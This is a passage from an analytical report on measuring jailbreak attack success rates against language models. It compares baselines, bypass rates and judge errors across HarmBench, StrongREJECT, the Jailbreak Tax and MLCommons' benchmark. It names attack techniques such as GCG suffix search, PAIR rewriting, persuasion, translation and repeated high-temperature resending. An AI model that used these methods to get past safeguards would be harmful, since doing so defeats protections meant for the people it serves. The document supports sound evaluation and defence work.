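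Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model, so readers can calculate how often the model refuses the requests that reach it. Suppose a service refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests. If the API blocked 60 of them, the model refused 38 of the remaining 40, or 95%. If the API blocked 90, the model refused only 8 of the remaining 10, or 80%. An attacker who got past the API's filter would have a much easier time with the second model. These rates are still imperfect measures of the model's safeguards, because a filter tends to catch the most obvious requests and leave the model with the harder ones. A filter on answers would also complicate the calculation, since the API could then block text that the model had already written.

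In Agarwal's figures for Kimi K3, the hosted version refused 98% of unsafe prompts and 70% of benign ones, while the weights alone refused 86.5% and 4%. If the model refused the same share of the prompts that reached it in both setups, the formula implies that Moonshot's filter blocked about 85% of the unsafe prompts and 69% of the benign ones. These are rough estimates because the reasoning mode also differed between the setups, but the many empty replies to harmless prompts also suggest that the filter was fairly indiscriminate.

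A bad filter can make the hosted system score worse than the weights alone. The index combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. If refusals had two-thirds of the weight, for illustration, a simple average of Agarwal's figures would give the hosted Kimi K3 about 75 points and the weights alone about 90. Moonshot's service refused more of the unsafe prompts, but someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that it was easier to misuse than the downloaded weights.

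Artificial Analysis's index leaves the safeguards on closed models switched on, while the two government institutes had them switched off. Each choice suits its purpose, but comparing closed models across the two means comparing different systems. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards, because results with strong safeguards on reveal little about how dangerous a model would be if they failed. xAI did a version of this for Grok 4, testing refusals with the safeguards in place and dangerous capabilities with them removed.

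With Claude Fable 5, even which model answered depends on where evaluators draw the boundary of the system they are testing. The API refuses flagged requests unless a developer has arranged for an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to try them instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators had to choose between a "pure" test of Fable 5 and a "practical" one that included refusals and fallbacks. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its separate index of general ability. If Opus 4.8 gave a harmful answer to a flagged request, a practical test would count it against Fable 5, even though Fable 5's filter had caught the request.

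## What does an attack success rate mean on a model that rarely refuses?

On a model that rarely refuses, an attack success rate mostly reflects what the model would have done anyway. If 80% of plain requests already get a harmful answer, an attack with an 80% success rate may have added nothing. The rate still measures how often the model gave harmful answers, but it is poor evidence that the attack bypassed a safeguard.

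### Subtracting the plain requests

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 requests to Vicuna-7B and Llama 2-7B, both plainly and with eight attacks. Vicuna answered 24% of the plain requests, and Llama 2 answered none. One of the attacks, GCG, uses an automated search to find a string of characters that makes a harmful answer more likely when added to the request. By the Qwen3 judge's count, GCG succeeded on 34% of the requests to Vicuna and 18% of those to Llama 2. These success rates make Vicuna look nearly twice as easy to jailbreak, but they don't account for the requests it answered without an attack.

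Let *A* be the ASR and *D* the direct compliance rate on the same requests. The attack's net gain is *A* − *D*:

$$\text{Vicuna: } 34 - 24 = 10 \text{ points} \qquad\qquad \text{Llama 2: } 18 - 0 = 18 \text{ points}$$

Measured this way, GCG achieved more against Llama 2, and the order of the two models reverses.

The evidence for this reversal is thin. The gains amount to five requests for Vicuna and nine for Llama 2, and the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 10 points, by a rough calculation that treats the runs as independent. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. The reversal also depends on the judge. GCG gained more on Vicuna than on Llama 2 with both the keyword rule (60 points versus 34) and the trained classifier (32 versus 4). The example shows that subtracting the success rate on plain requests can change a comparison, but not that Llama 2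 is the more vulnerable model.

Subtracting the plain rate from the ASR is also fair only if both are based on the same number of tries. GCG's search took 250 steps but ended with one response per request, the same number as each plain request got. Another attack in the study, which repeatedly rewrites the request, could draw up to 25 responses from Vicuna and scored 64%, while one that wraps the request in layers of fiction got one response and scored 32%. When the researchers gave both attacks at most five responses, and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fiction attack rose to 66%. If someone subtracted a plain rate based on one response from an ASR based on 25, some of the apparent gain would come from the extra tries.

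The net gain can also hide a good deal of movement. GCG succeeded on 17 of Vicuna's 50 requests, and 12 had worked plainly. The attack may have kept all 12 and added five, or it may have spoiled all 12 and succeeded on 17 others. In general, the share of requests that failed plainly and then worked under attack lies between two limits:

$$\max(0,\ A - D)\ \le\ \text{share newly answered}\ \le\ \min(A,\ 1 - D)$$

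The limits are 10% and 34% for Vicuna, and both are 18% for Llama 2 because no plain request worked on it. So GCG may have overcome more refusals in Vicuna than in Llama 2, but only matching the results request by request would show whether it did.

An attack can get fewer harmful answers than asking directly. Vicuna gave harmful answers 6% of the time when the requests were translated into less widely spoken languages, compared with 24% when they were in plain English. The researchers read one final response for each of the 50 translated requests, and 31 of these only translated the request back into English.

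### More models, and a clearer reversal

Older and larger results from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) support the point more convincingly. The paper compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defenses, and included plain requests as one of the methods. The table gives some of its success rates, in percent, on 200 short requests. In the PAIR attack, another language model keeps rewriting the request, and in PAP it adds persuasive arguments.

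| Model | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | 34.5 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5 | 90.0 | 65.5 | 16.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0 | 88.0 | 61.0 | 25.0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 74.0 | 75.0 | 68.5 | 27.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 83.0 | 90.5 | 70.0 | 31.1 |
| Zephyr 7B with R2D2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 57.5 | 20.7 |

Zephyr has a much higher GCG score than Llama 2, but GCG gained only 7.5 points on Zephyr, compared with 34.5 on Llama 2. On SOLAR it gained one point. These gaps are far larger than the one in the newer study and rest on four times as many requests. The models always chose the most likely next word, so randomness in their answers does not explain the differences. However, HarmBench does not reproduce the reversal for Vicuna and Llama 2, since GCG gained more on Vicuna (68.5 points) than on Llama 2.

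Ten of the 15 attacks that Mazeika and colleagues tried on Zephyr succeeded less often than the plain request, and one tied with it. A reader who saw only the PAP column would think Zephyr refused most harmful requests.

The last two rows are the most useful pair. In R2D2, a form of safety training, the researchers kept generating new GCG attacks against a model while teaching it to refuse them. They started from the base version of Mistral 7B and used Zephyr's training code, so the original Zephyr is a natural comparison. PAIR's ASR was 70.0% on Zephyr and 57.5% on the R2D2 model, a modest drop. But Zephyr already answered 83% of plain requests, so PAIR lowered that rate. The R2D2 model answered only 1% of plain requests, and PAIR got past its refusals on more than half of the requests. The 57.5% is therefore much stronger evidence of circumvention than the 70.0%.

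Attacks can lower the success rate for different reasons. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from November 2023 answered 35.0% of the plain requests but only 2.7% of the same requests inside well-known, human-written jailbreak prompts. OpenAI had probably trained the model to recognize prompts of that kind. Zephyr rarely refused, so PAIR's poor result there more likely came from rewrites that drifted from the original request.

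### What the rate estimates

People usually use the ASR from a test of 50 or 200 requests to support a broader claim, such as that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat it as an estimate of the probability that an attack will succeed under stated conditions, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates the survival rate of future patients. To define those conditions, an evaluator has to specify what counts as success, what wider pool of harmful requests the sample represents, and what the attacker is allowed to do.

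They argue that comparing two ASRs is meaningful if it meets two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing for the claim in question. The second, measurement validity, is that the ASRs measure those probabilities. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails the first requirement, however many patients take part.

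One of their examples is a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat. A method that picks the most promising of 392 responses scored 89%, while GCG, with one response per request, scored 31%. With 392 independent tries, even a plain request that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once about 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

In another example, PAP has an ASR of 16.4% on Vicuna 7B in HarmBench and 100% in the newer study by Nguyen and colleagues. HarmBench averages over all the persuasive versions of a request, while Nguyen and colleagues count a request as a success if any of five versions works. The two studies also used different requests and judges, and in the newer one Qwen3 both wrote the persuasive versions and judged the answers.

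Whether two attack success rates can be compared depends on what the comparison is meant to show, as well as on how they were measured. Zephyr's 90.5% and Llama 2's 34.5% show that Zephyr produced more harmful answers under GCG. But they are not a fair comparison of how well the two models' safeguards resisted GCG, because most of the successes on Zephyr were on requests it would have answered without the attack.

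### Requests that were never harmful

A model with safeguards can still have a high direct compliance rate if the requests are poorly chosen. In the earlier study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, the share of 160 plain requests that succeeded ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B. Yet Llama 2 7B answered none of the plain requests in the table above, and none of the 50 that Nguyen and colleagues sent once each. Its 31% in the earlier study is therefore probably due to the choice of requests rather than missing safeguards.

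Part of the explanation is that many of the 160 requests were ordinary questions. Others asked only whether the model could do something. One asked if it could help produce many social media posts for the user's political campaign. Llama 3 replied by asking for more details. Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that this clearly broke no rule, but a judge that counts any cooperative reply as a success would count it.

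A harmless request that succeeds both when asked plainly and under attack raises *D* and *A* equally, so it cancels out of the net gain. But the higher rates make the model seem to lack safeguards, even though nobody would want it to refuse such a request. It also leaves fewer requests on which an attack could make a difference. The 31% for Llama 2 is therefore evidence about the collection of requests at least as much as about the model.

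*A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the source of the Qwen3 judge's scoring instructions, describes an attempt to remove such requests in advance. The researchers dropped whole categories, such as lobbying, because models almost always answered them. They then used nine well-known models to filter out other requests that models readily answered, and finally removed vague or unanswerable ones by hand. Major models normally refuse the remaining 313 requests, so a success on a typical commercial chatbot probably does involve getting past a safeguard. A model that never refuses would still show a high success rate on these requests without any attack, because the filter selected for refusals by other models.

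### Is asking again an attack?

Repeating a plain request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues reached an 83% success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat by sending each plain request 50 times. In the earlier study, the best of the 17 attacks scored 88% on the same model. Most of the others scored below 60%, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so their results are not strictly comparable. Reaching 83% also required raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to 2.0. Chatbot users usually cannot change this setting.

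Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each question 100 times at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running downloaded models. The success rate was 50% according to the Qwen3 judge, 80% according to the trained classifier and 100% according to the keyword rule. An informal reading by hand put it at about 42%, which suggests that repetition did produce real harmful answers from a model that had refused every request the first time.

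When someone resends a refused request 100 times and gets an answer, the success seems more accurately described as a missed detection than a circumvention, because neither the request nor the model has changed. There is still a case for calling it an attack, since the sender is trying to get an answer that the developer meant to withhold, and often succeeds. The broad definition from Chouldechova and colleagues allows for this. Developers have reason to worry either way, and a developer who promises that a model will refuse should test more than one response.

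On a model that rarely refuses, the effect of repeated attempts has much less to do with safeguards. A second try may just give a better answer, as when a chatbot's second holiday itinerary avoids a mistake in the first. Chouldechova and colleagues also ran some of these tests on base Llama models, but found the chat models' results more interesting because the base models had not had the same safety training.

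The practical answer is to count repetition as part of the baseline. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that if an attack gets five responses per request, evaluators should also send the plain request five times. The difference can be large. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to any plain request 40% of the time. If the tries are independent, at least one of five will work with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^5 \approx 0.92$$

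An attack that scored 90% on this model in five tries would appear to gain 50 points over a single plain request, but it would gain nothing over five plain requests.

### When the judge is wrong

So far the counts of successes have mostly taken the judge's word for it. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for what happens when the judge makes mistakes. Let *α* be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected ASR is then

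$$E(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, an attack truly succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from both. On the first model, the judge recognizes 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the expected ASR is 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the expected ASR is 60%. The second model looks less safe, although only the judge's mistakes differ. Real judges can also make more mistakes on one model than on others. Two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harmful answers, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

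The formula also shows what judge errors do to the net gain. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on plain and attacked responses, subtracting one expected rate from the other gives

$$E(A - D) = (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,(\alpha_{\text{attack}} - \alpha_{\text{plain}})$$

A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on both plain and attacked responses would shrink a true gain of 20 points to 12, but it would not create a gain where there was none. However, attacks often produce odd text, which a judge may classify less accurately. Suppose an attack adds nothing, so that half the requests succeed with or without it, and the judge always recognizes 90% of the successes. If its FPR rises from 10% on plain responses to 30% on attacked ones, the measured rate rises from 50% to 60%, a false gain as large as GCG's gain on Vicuna.

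Refusals are fairly easy to recognize, so a judge faces a larger share of hard cases when the model rarely refuses. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on 330 responses that GPT-4o mini gave under attack, none of them refusals. Human labelers had counted only 73 of the responses (22%) as successful jailbreaks, whereas a rule that treats every non-refusal as a success would have given a success rate of 100%.

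The judges did much better than that. The best one, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, and it matched the labels 95.2% of the time. A judge using StrongREJECT's instructions matched them 93.0% of the time. One using JailbreakBench's instructions, which require a single overall verdict, matched them 85.5% of the time, and only 64.7% of the responses it counted as successes actually were.

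Those figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge counted 85 successes, while humans counted 73. Its ASR of 26% is close to the human figure of 22% because the 18 successes it missed partly offset the 30 it counted wrongly. That might be accurate enough for an evaluator who wants only a rough rate, but not for one trying to identify which refusals an attack overcame, since about a third of the claimed successes would be wrong.

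Repeated tries make false successes much more common. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% will wrongly count about 39.5% of failed requests as successes if it judges 50 independent responses to each. A judge that is accurate on individual responses can therefore badly overstate the success rate over many tries, and the 83% for Llama 2 could include some of these errors.

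### Attacks on a model with nothing to get past

An attack on an unaligned model cannot reveal much about circumvention, but it can reveal what the attack does to the answers. Souly and colleagues wanted to find out whether attacks make models less capable. They could not tell from a model that refuses, because an attack changes both how willing it is to answer and how good the answers are. Because their scoring gives refusals zero,

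$$\text{average score} = w \times q$$

where *w* is the share of responses that are not refusals and *q* is the average quality of those responses. If an attack raises *w* and lowers *q*, the score may go either way.

The researchers ran 37 attacks on Dolphin, a version of the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B trained to remove refusals. If Dolphin is willing to answer everything, then *w* stays at 1 whatever the attack, and any change in the score must come from *q*. The attacks that most reduced refusals in three safety-trained models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B) tended to give Dolphin the lowest scores. The researchers found the same pattern when they applied the attacks to 171 harmless questions from a general knowledge test and put those to GPT-4o.

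An example from the same work shows how this can inflate an ASR. A previous study had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and quoted the start of what looked like instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues reproduced the full answers, they found that GPT-4 had not refused but had given only vague advice about gathering materials and testing the device, with no useful information about explosives.

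The researchers also used Dolphin to produce harmful answers for checking their judge. Few of the attacks they had first chosen worked on the safety-trained models, so those models gave too few harmful answers to tell whether a judge could recognize one. Compared with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the StrongREJECT judge's scores were about 0.01 too high on average, and a keyword rule's were 0.48 too high.

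The main result depends on the assumption that Dolphin was fully willing to answer, but models often keep a few refusals after someone tries to remove them, as Halloran's did. If Dolphin kept some, an attack could have made it more willing while making its answers worse, and the damage to their quality would be larger than it seems. Some attacks also tell the model to answer in code or to avoid long words, so a low score may mean that Dolphin followed those instructions, not that it lost the ability to answer.

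A more serious problem is that they measured refusals in the safety-trained models with a keyword rule. An attack that reduces a model to gibberish will score well for willingness, because gibberish contains no refusal, and badly for quality on Dolphin. This alone could produce part of the pattern. The attacks would still damage the answers, but it would be less clear that the ones that really get past refusals do the most damage.

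### Harmless questions with known answers

Even experts find it hard to grade instructions for a weapon, and nobody wants to test them. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with definite answers, drawn from school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice biology. In some tests they used a system prompt to tell the model not to answer questions on the subject, and in others they trained it to refuse them. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the school mathematics questions with the system prompt and 95.5% after the training.

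They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on its existing safety training instead. They had another model rewrite school mathematics problems to involve bombs or drug dealing while keeping the same numbers and answers, and Claude refused 92.8% of them. To check that strange wording was not the problem, they also made versions about unicorns and magic potions.

They then ran eight kinds of attack and compared accuracy with that of the original, unrestricted model:

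$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Accuracy under attack covers only questions the model answered, so a refusal does not count as a wrong answer. A tax of zero means the answers were as good as the original model's.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. When the refusals came from a system prompt, PAIR cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics by 91%. The original model got 93.9% of the questions right, so PAIR left it with about 8% on the questions it answered. Filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy only a little, but on the biology questions it got past the refusals less than 20% of the time. PAIR and a related attack got answers from Claude more than 99% of the time and reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

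In one case, the question asked how much more one drug courier earned than another after 20 shipments. The correct answer was 20 kilograms. An attack with 100 examples got past the model's refusal, but the model's detailed solution ended with 7.

When the researchers countered the system prompt with another instruction telling the model to answer, it was as accurate as before, so the refusals themselves did not cause these losses. The losses were no smaller in larger models and did not consistently grow with harder questions, though PAIR cut accuracy by more than 80% on the hardest competition problems.

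Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack worked and how much it reduced accuracy. Souly and colleagues had found that the attacks that best overcame refusals tended to damage performance the most. The keyword rule may explain some of the disagreement, and eight kinds of attack are not many for finding a trend. The two studies also give very different impressions of PAIR, which Souly and colleagues rank among the few highly effective attacks. PAIR keeps rewriting a request until a judge rates the answer a success. A request for a disinformation essay can be reworded heavily and still produce the essay, but a mathematics problem may become unsolvable if the rewriting drops one number. Nikolić and colleagues tried instructing PAIR to leave the question itself unchanged, but the model doing the rewriting might not always follow that instruction.

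The tax is also less reliable when an attack rarely works. The original accuracy covers all the questions, but the accuracy under attack covers only those the model answered. If the attack worked mainly on easy questions, the tax would look too small.

To calculate the jailbreak tax, researchers need to know how well the model would have answered without its refusals. Anyone can measure this on a model that rarely refuses by asking it the questions plainly, but outsiders usually can't measure it on a commercial chatbot. Nikolić and colleagues therefore ask developers to give researchers access to unaligned versions.

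### Which claims the rate can support

GCG's 90.5% on Zephyr is evidence about harmful output. Under this attack, the model gave answers that the judge counted as harmful to 181 of 200 requests. For most purposes, the 83.0% rate without an attack is more informative, since a person with bad intentions would probably start by asking directly. Publishing only a low ASR could do harm. If PAP's 31.1% were the only published figure for Zephyr, a company choosing a model might wrongly think that Zephyr refuses most harmful requests.

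The 90.5% doesn't show whether GCG damaged the answers. HarmBench's judge counts a success whenever the model attempts the harmful task, so a malicious program full of bugs scores the same as one that works. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to keep a model's safety separate from its ability, which makes sense for measuring refusals. Measuring damage requires either a judge that scores usefulness or questions with known answers, along with the same model's results without GCG for comparison.

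Zephyr answered 166 of the 200 requests without an attack, so GCG can have circumvented a refusal in at most 34 cases. GCG succeeded on 181 requests (90.5%), so at least 15 of its successes must be new. An evaluator measuring circumvention could therefore claim that the attack turned between 7.5% and 17% of the requests from failures into successes, which is far below the 90.5% attack success rate.

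Even that range measures circumvention only if the plain requests failed because a safeguard stopped them. The model may instead have misunderstood them or given a useless answer. On a base model this could be the usual reason for failure, and an attack might only supply a usable format. On a model like Dolphin, where nearly every plain request works, the upper limit is close to zero, and an ASR of 100% would not be evidence that the attack had circumvented anything.

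## How can an evaluation tell absent safeguards from circumvented ones?

An evaluation can send each harmful request both plainly and with an attack, then compare the results request by request. Overall rates can hide many changes in individual results, as they did for GCG on Vicuna.

### Four possible results

Each request falls into one of four cells:

| | Harmful answer under attack | No harmful answer under attack |
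|---|---|---|
| **Harmful answer when asked directly** | *a* | *c* |
| **No harmful answer when asked directly** | *b* | *d* |

The letters stand for shares of all requests, so they add up to 1. The requests in *a* work with or without the attack, usually because no safeguard covers them, though a safeguard may also have missed them. The requests in *b* work only under attack, so any circumvention must be among them. The requests in *c* work when asked plainly but fail under attack. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Vicuna 50 requests in translation, successes fell from 12 to 3, so at least nine requests were in *c*. The requests in *d* fail both ways, because a safeguard held or because the model cannot do the task.

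Four measures follow from the table:

$$\text{direct compliance rate} = a + c \qquad\qquad \text{ASR} = a + b$$

$$\text{net change} = (a+b)-(a+c) = b - c \qquad\qquad \text{bypass rate} = \frac{b}{b+d}$$

The bypass rate is the share of requests that succeed with the attack, among those that fail without it. Wei and colleagues kept only prompts that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both refused. That selection leaves *a* and *c* nearly empty for those two models, so an ASR on these prompts is roughly a bypass rate.

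An evaluator also has to record why each plain request failed, because a high bypass rate alone does not prove circumvention. If an attack only gives a base model a format it can use, the request belongs in *b* even though no safeguard was involved.

### Two models that both score 92%

Suppose an attack succeeds on 92 of 100 requests to each of two models. One model answers 90 of the requests when asked plainly, and the other answers two. If the attack spoils none of the plain successes, the results are:

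| | Model that rarely refuses | Model that usually refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful both ways (*a*) | 90 | 2 |
| Harmful only under attack (*b*) | 2 | 90 |
| Harmful only when direct (*c*) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful neither way (*d*) | 8 | 8 |
| Direct compliance rate | 90% | 2% |
| ASR | 92% | 92% |
| Net change | 2 points | 90 points |
| Bypass rate | 2 of 10, or 20% | 90 of 98, or 92% |

The attack had almost no effect on the first model but got past most of the second model's refusals. The second model's ASR and bypass rate are nearly the same, which is why the ASR works reasonably well for chatbots that refuse almost everything.

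However, *c* could be above zero with the same overall rates. On the first model, the attack might have failed on eight requests that worked when asked plainly and succeeded on all ten that didn't. The ASR would still be 92%, but the bypass rate would be 100% instead of 20%. On the second model, the bypass rate could only be between 92% and 94%. Matching results request by request therefore matters most for models that rarely refuse.

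Even with matched results, ten requests are too few to estimate a bypass rate reliably. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 51% for 2 out of 10, and about 85% to 96% for 90 out of 98. An evaluator would need to send the first model about 1,000 requests to get 100 initially safe responses.

If the model answers every plain request, *b* + *d* is zero and the bypass rate is undefined. An evaluator should report it as undefined, because 0% would suggest that the safeguards held and 100% would suggest that they all failed, when there is no evidence that the model had any.

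### When chance looks like a bypass

Because responses vary between tries, some requests will fall in *b* by chance. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of giving a harmful answer to any request, and the attack makes no difference. If each request is tried once plainly and once under attack, and the tries are independent, 24% of requests will work only under attack and another 24% only when asked plainly. The net change is correctly zero, but the bypass rate is 0.24/0.60, or 40%.

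To find out how much of a bypass rate is luck, an evaluator can resend the plain requests and score the second batch as if it were an attack. A 45% bypass rate is weak evidence that an attack works if simply asking again gives 40%, but strong evidence if asking again gives 1%.

McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance. It ignores the requests that gave the same result both ways and calculates how often a fair coin would split the others so unevenly. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) used it to compare attacks with and without one defense. 43 attempts succeeded only without the defense and 15 only with it, a split very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.0003). The test treats all attempts as independent, but they included three runs of each request, so the evidence may be somewhat weaker than the *p*-value suggests.

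The same test does not show a significant gain for GCG on Vicuna at the usual 5% threshold. In the most favorable case, the attack kept all 12 plain successes and added five, which gives *p* = 0.06. Any other split would give a higher value. On the model that rose from 90% to 92%, a split of two to zero gives *p* = 0.5.

### MLCommons' Resilience Gap

Version 0.5 of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, released in October 2025, is probably the largest published benchmark based on this kind of comparison. Goel and colleagues began with 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' existing safety benchmark. The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard and were written to imitate both naive and knowledgeable users.

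Each prompt first goes to the model unchanged, and a language model acting as judge marks the response as violating or non-violating. A program then applies every attack tactic to every prompt. The tactics, which MLCommons does not publish, use methods such as role-play, misdirection and translation. The same judge marks the new responses, using the original prompt to identify what the attacker wanted.

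The main result is the Resilience Gap, the safe-response rate on the plain prompts minus the rate under attack. In terms of the four cells,

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = (b+d)-(c+d) = b-c$$

which is the same as the net change, averaged over all the tactics.

The benchmark tested 39 text models, and every one of them had a lower safe-response rate under attack. On average the rate fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a gap of 19.8 points. The average results by hazard, in order of the plain rate, were:

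| Hazard | Safe when asked plainly (%) | Safe under attack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 88.9 | 63.2 | 25.7 |
| Intellectual property | 88.1 | 65.9 | 22.3 |
| Privacy | 85.2 | 63.8 | 21.3 |
| Specialized advice | 84.9 | 64.6 | 20.3 |
| Non-violent crimes | 82.3 | 60.0 | 22.3 |
| Sex-related crimes | 81.9 | 61.9 | 20.0 |
| Defamation | 81.8 | 58.5 | 23.3 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 79.9 | 56.4 | 23.5 |
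| Child sexual exploitation | 77.3 | 59.2 | 18.2 |
| Violent crimes | 75.2 | 55.9 | 19.3 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 73.9 | 58.7 | 15.3 |
| Sexual content | 59.3 | 52.9 | 6.4 |

MLCommons also grades each model twice, once on plain prompts and once under attack, by comparing its share of violating responses with a reference model's. A model with at least three times the reference share is graded Poor. Under attack, 29 models dropped one grade, six dropped two, and four kept their grade. Keeping a grade is not always a good sign, because a model already graded Poor cannot drop further.

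A smaller test used 400 prompts and two attack tactics on five models that accept images. Under attack, their average safe-response rate fell from 83.3% to 58.0%, although one model's rate rose.

Goel and colleagues explain that testing for a jailbreak requires prompts that models refuse, and that the safety prompts serve this purpose. But their own judge rated the text models' answers to about a fifth of the plain prompts as violating. An attack that got a violating answer to one of those prompts had not necessarily circumvented a safeguard.

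The models are anonymous, and all have open weights. MLCommons started from a list of the 100 highest-ranked open models and skipped any that did not run easily, so the average describes models that were convenient to test. The average over tactics counts weak tactics as much as strong ones, which makes the gap smaller, whereas a real attacker would drop a tactic that didn't work.

### Movement in both directions

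Goel and colleagues also count how many responses go from safe to violating (*b*) and how many go from violating to safe (*c*), because a single gap doesn't show the two changes separately. They suggest that an attack might make a model safer because the model recognizes the attack or because the altered prompt confuses it.

The paper does not give the counts, but its results show that both kinds of change occurred. All but one of the tactics raised the safe-response rate of at least one text model. (The paper's text describes these cases as "fewer" safe responses, but its chart shows increases, so this is probably a slip.) In these cases *c* must be larger than *b*, so some plain successes must have failed under attack. All but one of the tactics also lowered some model's safe-response rate by more than 30 points.

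Without the counts, nobody can calculate a bypass rate. A gap of 20 points could mean that the attacks changed 20% of the responses from safe to violating and none back, or that they changed 35% from safe to violating and 15% back. If 80% of the plain responses were safe, the bypass rate would be 25% in the first case and 44% in the second.

A later version of the benchmark may fill this in. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate judge, more attacks and named models. But in June 2026 it still listed the benchmark as a v0.5 draft, and version 1.0 does not appear to have come out since.

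### Why a model with no safeguards can have a small gap

The Resilience Gap cannot exceed the plain safe-response rate, because a model cannot lose more safe responses than it had. A model with almost no safeguards might respond safely to 5% of plain requests and 3% of attacked ones, a gap of 2 points. A model with excellent safeguards that drops from 98% to 96% has the same gap.

HarmBench's results for PAIR show how badly the Resilience Gap can mislead. The gap would be −13 points for Zephyr, which had no safety training, and 56.5 points for the version with R2D2 safety training. Ranking the two by this gap would put Zephyr far ahead, even though it gave more harmful answers in both conditions.

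MLCommons' own results show a milder version of the problem. The four hazards with the lowest safe-response rates without attacks also have the four smallest gaps between that rate and the rate under attack. Sexual content has by far the smallest gap, which makes its safeguards look the strongest, but models gave safe responses least often there, both with and without attacks. The low starting rate explains only part of the small gap, because attacks also removed a smaller share of safe responses on sexual content (about 11%) than overall (about 25%).

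Safe-response rates before an attack can vary greatly, even among chat models. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), the rate on plain AdvBench requests ranged from 100% for Qwen-7B-Chat to 54.8% for DeepSeek-7B-Chat. An attack that defeated every safeguard in both models would lower Qwen's rate by 100 points and DeepSeek's by 54.8. DeepSeek would seem nearly twice as resilient because it gave fewer safe responses before the attack.

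Anyone who reports a Resilience Gap should therefore also report the plain safe-response rate. MLCommons reports both, but others may quote only the gap.

### What judge errors do to the gap

The judge in version 0.5 makes many mistakes. On a test set with known labels, it marked 17.1% of violating responses as safe and 29.7% of safe responses as violating. If those rates are the same with and without an attack, the judge-error formula given earlier implies

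$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - 0.171 - 0.297)\times\text{true gap} = 0.532\times\text{true gap}$$

A true gap of 90 points would therefore appear as about 48. The model would appear to drop from 69% to 21% safe answers, when the true drop was from 98% to 8%.

The judge's error rates cannot have been the same for plain and attacked prompts, however. With a false violating rate of 29.7%, even a perfectly safe model would score only 70.3%, but the average score on plain prompts was 79.9%. The judge can have wrongly flagged only about 20% of safe responses to plain prompts on average, and perhaps far fewer. MLCommons measured the published rates on examples it had altered with the attack tactics, so those rates are probably more accurate for responses to attacked prompts.

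A difference like this is not surprising, because attacks often produce odd text. MLCommons had already replaced its earlier judge, partly because it had designed that judge for settings where most responses are safe.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* says that using one judge throughout "isolates the impact of the attacks", but this is true only if the judge makes the same mistakes with and without an attack. Suppose a model gives safe responses to 90% of requests in both cases. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of safe responses to plain prompts and 29.7% of those to attacked prompts, and misses 17.1% of violating responses in both, the model will score 83% without the attack and 65% with it. This false gap of about 18 points is nearly as large as the benchmark's average gap.

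The published error rates leave the true average gap between plain and attacked prompts very uncertain. If those rates hold for the attacked responses, a measured safe-response rate of 60.1% corresponds to a true rate of about 81%. If the judge made no errors on the plain responses, their true rate was 79.9%, and the attacks did not make the models less safe on average. If the judge wrongly flagged a fifth of the safe plain responses, the models were almost perfectly safe on plain prompts, and the true gap was about 19 points. The error rates therefore do not rule out an average effect of zero, though that is hard to believe when so many tactics had large effects on particular models.

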